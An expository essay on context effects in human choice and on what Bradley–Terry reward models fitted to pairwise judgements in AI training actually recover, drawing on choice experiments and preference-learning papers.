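# When latent preferences can be inferred from context-dependent human pairwise judgements

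## Preferences, pairwise judgements and context effects

A pairwise judgement is a report of which of two options is better or preferred. Economists and psychologists collect these judgements to work out what people value, and AI developers collect them in bulk to train their systems. All of them are mainly interested in the preference behind the answer. That preference is hard to infer because people's answers also depend on things other than the two options, such as what else was on offer, how the page looked and what they happened to notice.

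Suppose a traveller is choosing between two flights. Flight A costs $300 and takes 11 hours, with two stops. Flight B costs $500 and takes 8 hours, with one stop. The traveller picks A. Then the booking site adds a third flight, which is the same trip as B but costs $560, so nobody should want it. The traveller now picks B.

The traveller may prefer A, and the third flight muddled the second choice. Or the traveller may prefer B, and the third flight helped them see that $500 is a decent price for an 8-hour trip. It's also possible that the traveller had no settled view on trading $200 against three hours, and formed one on the spot each time. Only the first two explanations assume a latent preference, which is a ranking or value that exists in a person before anyone asks the question and that influences the answer.

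There is also a duller possibility, which is that the traveller was close to indifferent and flipped by chance.

### Value plus noise

People contradict themselves even when nothing around them changes. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed several decades of choice experiments and found that people typically change their minds on about a quarter of pairs of similarly valuable gambles when the same pair comes round again. In one experiment from their review, by John Hey, 53 people faced the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions, and their pay depended on what they chose. On average they reversed 11% of their choices between the first session and the second, and still reversed 9% between the fourth and the fifth. Not one of them was fully consistent across the first two. (Hey didn't let people declare a tie, so some of those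 reversals may be coin flips between gambles they liked equally.)

So a single changed choice, like the traveller's, is very weak evidence of anything. Better evidence is how often people pick each option, and whether those frequencies change with the context.

The usual way to connect such frequencies to a latent preference is a random utility model. Each option has some value to the person, plus noise that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses the available option with the highest total. As Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues point out in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, the model has content because it requires the distribution of those totals to stay the same whatever else is on offer. For a finite list of options, an equivalent description is sometimes easier to think with: the person draws a complete ranking at random from a fixed probability distribution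 over rankings, then chooses the highest-ranked option available.

If the noise is independent across options and follows one particular distribution (the extreme value distribution), the chance of choosing option i over option j comes out as

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the scores of the two options. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts. Add 10 to every score and no probability changes, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

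Researchers use the formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. If 73% of travellers choose A over B, then A's score must be about 1 higher than B's. Such scores can always be computed for a single pair, but they represent a preference only if further conditions hold.

### What AI developers do with pairwise judgements

The same formula is central to AI training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and marks the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible. This reward model can score responses that no human has read. Developers then train the original model to produce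 high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing too far from its initial behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Programs can often check answers in mathematics and coding, so developers no longer need human judgements for everything. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human preferences, which remain necessary for subjective qualities like tone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, uses Bradley–Terry reward models to guide the training of chat characters in a live product and to help evaluate the results. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) applies a reward model trained on human comparisons to the question of what an AI agent may disclose about people. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company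 gives to crowd workers. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, gives the general rule that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. A wrong judgement is also hardest to tell from an unusual taste in those cases.

### Three context effects on one diagram

A context effect is a change in people's choices between the same options caused by a change in context, usually the addition of another option. Psychologists have mostly studied three such effects, and a single drawing can show how they differ.

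Two flights can be plotted on a graph where cheaper flights are further right and faster flights are higher up. Flight A is cheap and slow, so it sits at the lower right. Flight B is faster but more expensive, so it sits above and to the left of A. Neither is better on both attributes. A third flight, the decoy, is then added in one of three places near B.

A decoy placed directly to the left of B, as in the opening example (8 hours, $560), is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A, because it is faster than A. If adding it makes people choose B more often, that is the attraction effect. B is the target (the option the decoy is expected to help) and A is the competitor. Rieskamp and colleagues list demonstrations with gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates. The effect also occurs in judgements that don't involve taste. Trueblood et al. (2013) asked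 students to pick the largest of three rectangles. Two had equal areas on average, and the third, the decoy, was a slightly smaller version of one of them. With the most effective kind of decoy, 69% of participants showed the effect.

If the decoy moves far up and to the left, beyond B, it becomes a direct flight that takes 5 hours and costs $700, and B becomes the middle option. If B gains from this change, the gain is called the compromise effect. Itamar Simonson first demonstrated it with cameras. People were roughly indifferent between any two, but when offered all three they chose the middle one more often than either extreme.

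In the last case, the decoy is close to B, at 7 hours 50 minutes and $510, so some people like it slightly more than B and some slightly less. Adding it usually helps A relative to B. This is the similarity effect, and A is the target. The classic example, from the economist Gerard Debreu, is a music lover who prefers a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of the Debussy quartet. Adding a second recording of the Eighth, under a different conductor, makes the Debussy the most likely single choice, because the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that would otherwise have gone to one.

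The boundaries between these cases are less clear than they look in the drawing. A flight slightly worse than B is also similar to B, so the attraction effect and the similarity effect both apply and predict opposite shifts. Davis-Stober and colleagues therefore want researchers to state whether they claim that an effect will occur in a given set-up or only that it can.

### Which rule each effect breaks

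Two rules separate the effects that a latent value could survive from the one that does real damage to the idea.

Under the stricter rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists use this name for several different conditions, so some writers prefer "constant ratio rule". Under the weaker rule, regularity, adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The Bradley–Terry model, in its standard extension to three or more options, obeys both rules. Random utility models in general always obey regularity but can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. They obey regularity because if B ranks first among three options on a given occasion, it would also have ranked first among the original two, so adding the third can reduce how often B is chosen but can't increase it.

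Suppose travellers split evenly between A and B when those are the only flights. The shares below are invented, but they show the typical pattern of each effect.

| Third flight | A | B | Third | Effect | Independence | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | – | – | – |
| 8 h, $560 | 40% | 57% | 3% | Attraction | Broken | Broken |
| 5 h, $700 | 25% | 45% | 30% | Compromise | Broken | Holds |
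| 7 h 50, $510 | 46% | 28% | 26% | Similarity | Broken | Holds |

All three effects change the odds between A and B, so they break independence. The attraction row is the only one in which an existing flight's share rises, which also breaks regularity. The table shows weak versions of the compromise and similarity effects, which do not break regularity. Both effects also have strong versions, in which the target's own share rises, and Davis-Stober and colleagues show that these do break regularity.

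The similarity row is easy to explain without anyone changing their preferences, because travellers who want speed used to take B and now divide between two nearly identical flights. The compromise row is harder to explain, because A lost 25 points to the direct flight and B lost only 5. Fixed rankings can produce that pattern only if most of the people who now take the fastest and most expensive flight have the slowest and cheapest as their second choice, and few travellers rank flights that way.

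No stock of rankings can produce the attraction row. The attraction effect has had so much attention because it counts against every model in which people bring fixed values plus noise to the choice, including Bradley–Terry. It is less clear how much weight to give it. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that it is the only evidence against regularity in the review by Rieskamp and colleagues. They also describe an experiment in which William McCausland and co-workers had people choose from every possible subset of a menu and tested all the conditions that random utility implies. McCausland and co-workers found strong evidence against random utility for 4 of 141 participants. The other 137 didn't necessarily have stable values, but violations of random utility may well be rarer on ordinary menus than on ones built around a decoy.

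The table shows shares in a group, so a shift in those shares needn't mean that context changed any individual's preferences. If half the travellers cared mainly about price and half mainly about speed, the group would show the similarity effect even if every traveller were perfectly consistent. The same is true of AI preference data, which usually pool many annotators.

### Three senses of context

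So far "context" has meant the other options on offer, or choice-set context. Two further senses matter just as much in practice.

Presentation context is the order, layout, wording and timing with which people see the options. It can vary while the options stay the same. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth's *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* describes experiments in which researchers presented the same information in a table with the options in columns instead of rows. This change alone weakened some of the three effects and reversed others.

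Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but that nobody recorded. Context in either of the other two senses can be hidden. If a company logs which response appeared on the left, an analyst can look for a bias towards the left and correct for it; otherwise, the position becomes hidden context. Datasets almost never record how tired the annotator was, which comparison came just before, or whether the annotator read past the first paragraph. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to the interface affect users.

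It might seem that pairwise judgements escape the first kind of problem. All three effects need a third option, and an annotator who compares two responses sees only two. But the other option in the pair is itself a context. Rieskamp and colleagues give an example with three gambles of nearly equal expected value:

- A: a 29% chance of $3
- B: a 5% chance of $17.50
- C: a 9% chance of $9.70

People chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time. Adding the score gaps that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for those two figures predicts that A should beat C 79% of the time, but the observed figure was 51%. The reported explanation is that B and C offer similar chances of winning, so people comparing them attend to the prizes, and B's prize is nearly twice as big. In comparisons with A, the chances differ a lot, so people attend to them again. The attribute weight, meaning how much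 a feature counts in a choice, depends on what an option is compared with.

Context can reverse the order of choice percentages even when the underlying values stay the same. In an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but one typically varied by 5 cents and the other by 50. Against a sure loss of 1 cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk one 56%, which suggests they preferred the low-risk gamble. Against a sure gain of 1 cent, the figures were 30% and 50%, which suggests the opposite. Reading each percentage as a measure of liking would therefore imply that preferences had changed. Busemeyer and James Townsend later explained the reversal without assuming such a change. In their account, a one-cent difference is easy to detect when the gamble barely varies and hard to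 detect when it varies widely, so the percentages for the low-risk gamble are further from 50% in both cases.

Options seen earlier can also affect a judgement. Amos Tversky and Simonson distinguished the local context, which is the current set of options, from the background context, which comes from earlier sets. An annotator who has just read five excellent answers may judge the next pair by a different standard, and a file of pairwise judgements usually doesn't show that history.

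Restricting people to two options therefore removes one source of context dependence but leaves several others. It also rules out the most direct test, which is to see whether adding a third option makes people choose B more often. Pairs do permit an indirect check called the triangle inequality, which follows from regularity. It requires that the probability of choosing A over C be no greater than the probability of choosing A over B plus that of choosing B over C, and likewise for every other ordering of the three. The choices between the gambles above satisfy this inequality, so although they are inconsistent with Bradley–Terry scores, they could still come from fixed values plus a more complicated kind of noise. A bad fit to the Bradley–Terry formula is therefore not by itself evidence that there was no preference to find.

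### Inherent and constructed preferences

Two hypotheses about the traveller remain. The first is that the traveller has an inherent preference, which is stable across contexts, usually because experience formed it. If so, the $560 flight interfered with how the traveller expressed that preference, and a careful enough observer could in principle correct for the interference. The second is that the preference is constructed, meaning that the traveller formed it while answering, from whatever the question and the options brought to mind. If so, the traveller had no prior preference for the $560 flight to interfere with, but formed one preference from a list of two flights and another from a list of three, and neither is more real than the other.

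Spektor and colleagues take the second view, that people construct preferences from the circumstances and the available options. Rieskamp and colleagues write that choices "do more than reveal preferences", which allows for the possibility that choices reveal some existing preferences, and they consider many of the dependencies on context quite reasonable. Both hypotheses can also be true of the same person, who may have firm views about legroom but none about the dollar value of an hour.

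The traveller's two choices are compatible with either hypothesis. So is a set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits well, because people who construct their answers the same way each time will look consistent while the context stays the same. The hypotheses predict different choices when the context changes. Someone with an inherent preference who has flown both routes a dozen times should pick the same flight whether or not the $560 one is on the list, while someone who constructs the preference afresh could keep switching as the list changes.

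## What a fitted score recovers from pairwise data

A researcher can fit Bradley–Terry scores to a set of pairwise judgements whether or not the judges had preferences for the scores to measure. Most statistical work on the model assumes that true scores exist and examines how many judgements are needed to estimate them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, drops that assumption and examines what fitting the model recovers from the data.

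Each line of the file holds a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. For any two responses to a prompt, the lines show how often each beat the other. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of these percentages the conditional preference distribution. For a given prompt, the entry for responses a and b is

ω(a over b) = P(a wins, b loses) / [P(a wins, b loses) + P(b wins, a loses)]

If annotators compared a and b 300 times and chose a 200 times, the entry is 2/3. Pairs that nobody compared have no entry. The entries don't record who answered, how strongly they felt or why they chose as they did.

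### The product rule

The condition under which scores can reproduce every percentage is easiest to write in odds. A 2/3 chance of winning is odds of 2, and a 40% chance is odds of 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of a over b are exp(s_a − s_b), which is the same as exp(s_a) divided by exp(s_b). Pukdee and colleagues turn this into an exact test. Scores can reproduce the percentages if and only if each response has a positive number h such that

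odds(a over b) = h(a) / h(b)

for every pair that someone has compared. The score is then the logarithm of h.

Now take three responses and multiply the odds around the loop:

odds(a over b) × odds(b over c) × odds(c over a) = h(a)/h(b) × h(b)/h(c) × h(c)/h(a) = 1

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one item is preferred to another equal the ratio of their scores, so multiplying the odds around a cycle of comparisons cancels the scores and gives one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this product rule to work from the 1950s and 1960s. They mention a comparison with arbitrage, in which a trader who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars at consistent exchange rates should end up with the original sum.

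Conversely, if annotators have compared every pair and the rule holds for every three responses, then scores exist. We can define h(a) as the odds of a over any fixed reference response c, and the rule then gives odds(a over b) = h(a)/h(b). If some pairs are missing, the odds around longer loops must also multiply to 1.

The three gambles in the review by Rieskamp and colleagues break the rule badly, since the odds around their loop multiply to about 3.6.

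Checking the rule that score gaps determine preference percentages requires at least three responses to the same prompt. With only two responses per prompt, the data contain no loops of comparisons to check for consistency, so some score gap will match any percentage. In that case, the substantive assumptions are in the neural network that generalizes scores across prompts.

### Winners and losers drawn independently

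Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to produce data that satisfies the condition. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution of responses, p+, and the loser comes independently from another, p−. Then a beats b with probability proportional to p+(a) × p−(b), and b beats a with probability proportional to p+(b) × p−(a). The ratio of the first to the second has the required form, with h(a) = p+(a)/p−(a).

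A developer could take all the winners from a strong language model and all the losers from a weak one, without asking anyone to judge them. The Bradley–Terry formula would still hold exactly, but a response's score would measure how much more often the strong model produces it than the weak one does, rather than how much anyone prefers it.

Conversely, any percentages that obey the formula could have come from such a process, but they need not have. In ordinary annotation, a system draws two responses and a person picks one. Learning that the loser was excellent makes it more likely that the winner was excellent too, so the winner and loser are not independent, even if the person follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

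Pukdee and colleagues propose independence as a diagnostic. Their example of a likely violation is a dataset in which an editor creates each winning response by rewriting the losing one. The warning is sensible, but ordinary annotation data could fail a test of independence even when Bradley–Terry scores fit the data exactly. The product rule is a better test where the data contain loops.

### What the fit does when the rule fails

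Suppose annotators prefer a to b two-thirds of the time and b to c two-thirds of the time, but prefer a to c only 40% of the time. The odds around the loop are 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. To satisfy the rule, a would have to beat c 80% of the time. No set of scores can match all three rates, but software will still return a best fit.

Pukdee and colleagues prove what "best" means here. For a pair with observed percentage p and fitted percentage q, the average penalty in the standard fitting procedure is

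−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This splits into two parts. One depends only on p, so changing the scores can't affect it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero when they match. The fit therefore minimises the total divergence across all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If the percentages obey the product rule, the divergence can reach zero, and with unlimited data the fit reproduces them exactly. Otherwise, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest weighted divergence from the data, so the result depends on the weights.

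Setting the slope of the penalty to zero shows that the best scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If annotators compare each pair once, a wins 2/3 + 0.40 = 1.07 times on average, b wins 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.00 times, and c wins 1/3 + 0.60 = 0.93 times. The scores that match these totals are about 0.09 for a, 0 for b and −0.09 for c. The fit therefore ranks a above c, although 60% of the direct judgements between them favour c.

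If annotators keep the same tendencies but compare a with c three times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores become about −0.08 for a, 0 for b and 0.08 for c, which reverses the entire order.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted, equal numbers | Fitted, a–c three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 67% | 52% | 48% |
| b over c | 67% | 52% | 48% |
| a over c | 40% | 54% | 46% |

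The switch happens when a–c comparisons are 5/3 times as common as each of the others. A developer may have good reasons to compare some pairs more often, such as focusing on close calls. But when the product rule fails, which response gets the highest score depends partly on how often each pair is compared.

The problem can't be detected from the scores alone. In the equal-numbers case, each observed percentage differs from the fitted one by 14.4 points, always in the direction of the loop from a to b to c and back to a. Each response does 14.4 points better than its fitted percentage against one rival and 14.4 points worse against the other, so its win total matches the fitted total. Hamilton and colleagues explain that win totals are a sufficient statistic for this model, so given how often each pair met, no other detail of the results affects the estimated scores. A second group of annotators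 who chose at the fitted rates of 52%, 52% and 54% would produce the same scores.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They gave 16 responses known scores between −1 and 1, generated judgements from them, and then made a second version by adding up to 20 three-way loops per prompt that did not change the expected win totals. With 131,072 judgements, the fit recovered the known scores about equally well from both versions. Typical errors were 0.10 without the loops and 0.07 with them. But the predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points without the loops and 6.6 with them.

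Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016) note in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable* that the usual fitting algorithm converges even on data that no Bradley–Terry model can represent, so convergence does not show that the model fits. They devised a separate test that runs in constant time. It assumes that the tester can look up the exact percentage of people who prefer one item to the other for any pair, which is not possible with a limited number of human judgements.

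A small error in the scores can also have a large effect when a language model is trained on them. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), idealised training on a reward multiplies the initial probability of each response by exp(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities, where β sets how strongly the scores change them. With β at 10, the gap of 0.18 between a and c makes a about six times as likely relative to c as it was before training, even though most annotators who compared the two directly preferred c.

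### Pooling people who disagree

A loop can come from one person whose attention shifts between pairs, as may have happened with the gambles. A group of perfectly consistent people can also break the product rule if they disagree with each other and the data don't record who made each judgement.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a fit recovers in that case. In their model, hidden context includes the annotator's identity, random lapses of judgement, and instructions that differ between annotators. An option's value to the annotator depends on the option and the hidden context. The annotator always picks the option with the higher value, so all the apparent randomness comes from pooling judgements made in different contexts.

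The fitted scores provably rank options by their Borda counts if there is unlimited data, pairs are drawn uniformly at random and every option has a separate, unrestricted score. An option's Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is its average probability of beating the other options.

Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof from the same condition on wins. At the best fit, each option's predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn rival equals its actual chance, which is its Borda count. (An option drawn against itself counts as a tie.) The predicted chance is the same strictly increasing function of the score for every option, so a higher Borda count means a higher score, and vice versa. The key equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's work on rating chess players in the 1920s.

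For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest fitted score, even though A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply that A would beat B only 42% of the time. No one in the group ranks the options in the order B, A, C.

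A company that wants to avoid annoying its users might well still choose B, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options, and they report the classic complaint that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. But choosing a compromise for a group is a different task from measuring a preference that somebody has.

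The theorem also implies that the score depends on which responses are in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem from uniform sampling to any distribution of candidate responses, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a similarly weighted Borda count. In the example, B leads only because it always beats C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, A scores highest. The fit therefore introduces its own context effect, because the presence of C changes the order of A and B even though nobody's ranking of the two depends on C.

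This can easily happen by accident with language models, since a batch of sampled responses often contains several paraphrases of the same answer, and each extra paraphrase of C helps B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, produces the same Borda ordering. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the original theorem again without the penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues allowed for.

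Developers often reduce several people's labels for a pair to a majority verdict before fitting, which can also change the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests, so it comes first, even though the people and their answers are the same.

People who understand how the scoring works may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to like C better than B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would get the top score. Paid annotators with no stake in the outcome have little reason to do this, but users who want a product to behave in a certain way might.

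### Strength of preference and restricted scores

A pairwise judgement records which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A score fitted to the users' judgements is low for responses that mention the grants, though the benefit to the few who need them is much larger than the inconvenience to everyone else.

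The fit can depart from the majority and from average benefit at the same time, so majority rule doesn't explain this. In another of their examples, 60% of people value one option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For a second option, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values a third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. In every pair, a majority prefers the option with the higher average, yet the fit ranks the second option first.

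If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every option, the fitted score ranks options by average value under mild conditions. This assumption describes occasionally careless annotators reasonably well, but it describes people who want different things poorly, because they disagree more about some options than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful response in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without marking which instruction applied. They then used each model to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response for 52% of the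 prompts, the harmlessness model for 4% and the pooled model for 25%.

So the pooled score measured neither quality cleanly. But this experiment is weak evidence for Borda count in particular, since almost any way of blending the two objectives would give an intermediate figure. A small simulation in the same paper is better evidence, because the fitted scores closely followed Borda count where it differed from average value.

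Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because they compute scores from features of the text. This restriction can cause failures that Borda count alone never would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents a proof by Ge and colleagues that a Bradley–Terry fit with linear scores can reverse a unanimous preference. In their construction, two options are nearly identical and every voter prefers the same one. The preferred option has slightly less of one feature and slightly more of another. Comparisons among the remaining options force a large positive weight onto the first feature, so the preferred option gets the lower score.

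### Why a good fit is not enough

Even if the percentages obey the product rule, the annotators all agree, and the fit is perfect, the quantity being inferred may not be identified, meaning that no amount of data could single out one value for it.

Some of the limits are minor. Only score gaps between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so a poem with a score of 3 isn't necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1. Rawat gives a small example in which someone decides whether to keep or replace an engine at low and high mileage. The inferred rewards have the right gap between the two actions in each state, but they are 0.76 too low in one state and 0.10 too high in the other.

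The compared responses must also differ in the features that matter. Liu and colleagues show that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If the two responses in every pair are equally long, for instance, the judgements can't determine how much length counts.

Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. It takes the two scoring functions that are hardest to tell apart and compares how much they disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the pairs of interest. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 judgements from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself agreed with 82% of the test labels. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets with low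 connectivity managed 74% and 75%. A general dataset with the highest connectivity reached 78%, and the researchers explain its shortfall by its smaller score gaps, which are easier to get the wrong way round. (The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not with people.)

Other ambiguities remain even with perfect coverage. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options, one of which is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, the other option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average value is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer each option, so no method can determine from their judgements which option is better on average, however many judgements it has.

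The case that matters most for context is a bias that attaches to individual options. Suppose annotators respond to the quality of an answer but are also swayed by its length, and the two simply add up:

| Response | Quality | Effect of length | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Long | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Annotators choose the medium response over the short one 57% of the time, the long over the medium 57% and the long over the short 65%. These percentages satisfy the product rule exactly. In general, if each option has quality q and bias b, then h = exp(q + b) is still one positive number per option, so the same terms cancel as before. The fit recovers the sum of quality and bias perfectly, and in this example that sum ranks the three responses in the reverse order of their quality.

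A second group of annotators who ignore length but still find the long answer best, with qualities of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, would produce the same percentages for every pair. The product rule can reveal a distortion that changes from one pairing to the next, as in the gambles, but not one that affects an option the same way in every comparison.

Testing the reward model on fresh judgements doesn't solve this. If the same annotators supply the test data, their taste for length will be in it too, and the model will still predict their choices well. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model of how people would share out scarce humanitarian aid. Nowak writes that "On real preference data there is no answer key", and therefore tested the model on an artificial population with known preferences. Such a test can show whether a method recovers preferences when its assumptions hold, but not whether real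 people meet those assumptions.

The taste for length may not be a bias. Some readers want a longer answer, and for them its length is part of what makes it better. Others skim and take length as a sign of effort. Both groups would produce the same percentages, but only the first would be reporting a preference for the longer text.

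## Whether context effects fade with experience

Experiments can test for a prior preference more directly than a fitted model can. Researchers give people a chance to form a preference, then vary the context and see whether their choices still change.

The traditional view is that people judge an option against the options shown with it only when they have no settled preference. If this is right, context effects should shrink with experience and eventually disappear, and researchers could measure latent preferences by asking experienced people.

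The prediction has some indirect support. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, list earlier studies in which the attraction effect weakened when shoppers had information about the brands, when product descriptions were precise, and when people weren't indifferent between the target and the competitor. But people learn about the product from a brand name or a precise description, which is different from learning what they like.

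"Experience" also covers several things that usually come together. Someone buying a tenth pair of running shoes has worn the other nine, has made the same kind of choice nine times, and has probably spent more time thinking about running shoes than a first-time buyer. Any one of these could change context effects on its own.

### Choosing jobs and then doing them

Liu and Trueblood (2023), in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested the prediction on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers chose between such tasks, a kind of choice familiar to them. Each task had several screens of circles and squares, and the worker had to count one of the two shapes on each screen. Tasks varied in length (the number of screens) and difficulty (the number of shapes per screen).

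Job X had four screens of 12 shapes and job Y had three screens of 16, so each had 48 shapes in total. To test the compromise effect, the researchers added either a longer, easier job, which made X the middle option, or a job with two screens of 24, which made Y the middle option. To test the attraction effect, they added a slightly worse version of X or Y. The worse version of Y, for example, had three screens but more than 16 shapes on each.

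The job descriptions gave these numbers in full, so workers had to learn only how much they minded a long job compared with a hard one. Many earlier studies of experience had mixed this kind of learning with learning about the options themselves. Liu and Trueblood compare those studies to shopping for a mattress by lying on several, where the shopper learns both how firm each mattress is and how firm a mattress they like.

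Results from that kind of study are hard to interpret. In experiments by Ert and Lejarraga, Hadar and colleagues, and Spektor and colleagues, people had to learn what the options were worth by sampling their outcomes. Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan (2026), in *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, report that the attraction effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in these studies, while a later experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues found the standard effect. A weak effect here could mean that people had formed settled preferences, or that they never noticed the decoy was worse than the target because they had seen only a handful of random payoffs.

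Liu and Trueblood's workers went through three blocks. In one, they made 40 choices between jobs without doing any of them. In another, they made 40 choices and did the chosen job each time. In the third, a counting-only block that came either first or last, they did each of the eight jobs once without choosing. This block made little difference to what people chose, so the researchers pooled the data into two groups, according to which of the two choice blocks came first.

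The researchers recruited 200 people for Experiment 1, and 199 finished. They dropped the 40 who counted least accurately, which left 159. Workers earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $0.50 for accuracy, so they had a small reason to avoid jobs they would get wrong. Experiment 2 was a preregistered repeat with 157 people after similar exclusions. It showed the jobs in a table and gave partial credit for near misses, whereas in Experiment 1 one wrong count meant no credit for the job.

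### A new preference and an old effect

Workers chose X less often after doing the jobs, apparently because they had found that they preferred a short, hard job (Y) to a long, easy one (X). In Experiment 1, among workers who started by only choosing jobs without doing them, 51% chose X when X and Y were the only two on offer. That fell to 34% once they had to do the jobs they chose. In Experiment 2, it fell from 46% to 32%.

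Repetition alone can't explain this. In Experiment 1, the group that did the jobs from the start chose X only 34% of the time in its first 40 choices, so the gap between the groups was there before either had more practice at choosing than the other. This group still chose X only 30% of the time in its second block, when it no longer had to do the jobs. That looks more like learning than like people thinking harder because they'll have to do the jobs.

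A developer who fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the pairs would get a gap of about zero from the inexperienced workers and 0.65 in favour of Y from the same workers later on. Neither comparison included a decoy, so a pairwise judgement can mislead about what people will want after trying the options even when no third option is present.

Liu and Trueblood measured the context effects by taking each job's share of choices when the decoy was meant to help it and subtracting its share when the decoy was meant to help the other job. A standard effect gives a positive number. For the compromise effect, every number was negative, so workers were less likely to choose a job when it was in the middle. In the group that chose first, the figure for job X went from −0.25 to −0.16 after people did the jobs, and the figure for job Y went from −0.18 to −0.35. The average barely changed, and if anything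 the effect got slightly stronger. Experiment 2 had similar results.

The attraction effect was also reversed, but it was much weaker and responded less consistently to experience. Liu and Trueblood conclude that experience reduced neither effect. But in the Experiment 1 group that chose first, the attraction figures shrank from about −0.10 for both jobs to −0.01 for X and −0.04 for Y when people did the jobs. This change differed significantly from the other group's. In Experiment 2, the figures started at about −0.04 and −0.05 and didn't shrink. So only Experiment 1 fits the prediction that the effect fades, and the effects are too small for either experiment to be strong evidence.

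Experiment 3 tested whether the reversals came from having to do the jobs. Another 86 people, after exclusions, made hypothetical choices about light bulbs, chocolate eggs, cars, gambles and neighbourhoods, with the same numbers for the two main options as before. The compromise effect was reversed in all five cases. The target got between 30% and 42% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. There was no reliable attraction effect in either direction. The reversed compromise effect therefore didn't require any experience of the options.

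### Learning what matters and learning how to compare

Liu and Trueblood's explanation is that experience taught people how much weight to give each attribute. After a few dozen jobs, a worker knows that an extra screen is more annoying than a few extra shapes. This changes whether the worker chooses X or Y, but not necessarily how they compare jobs, such as whether they judge each one on its own or against the others on the page.

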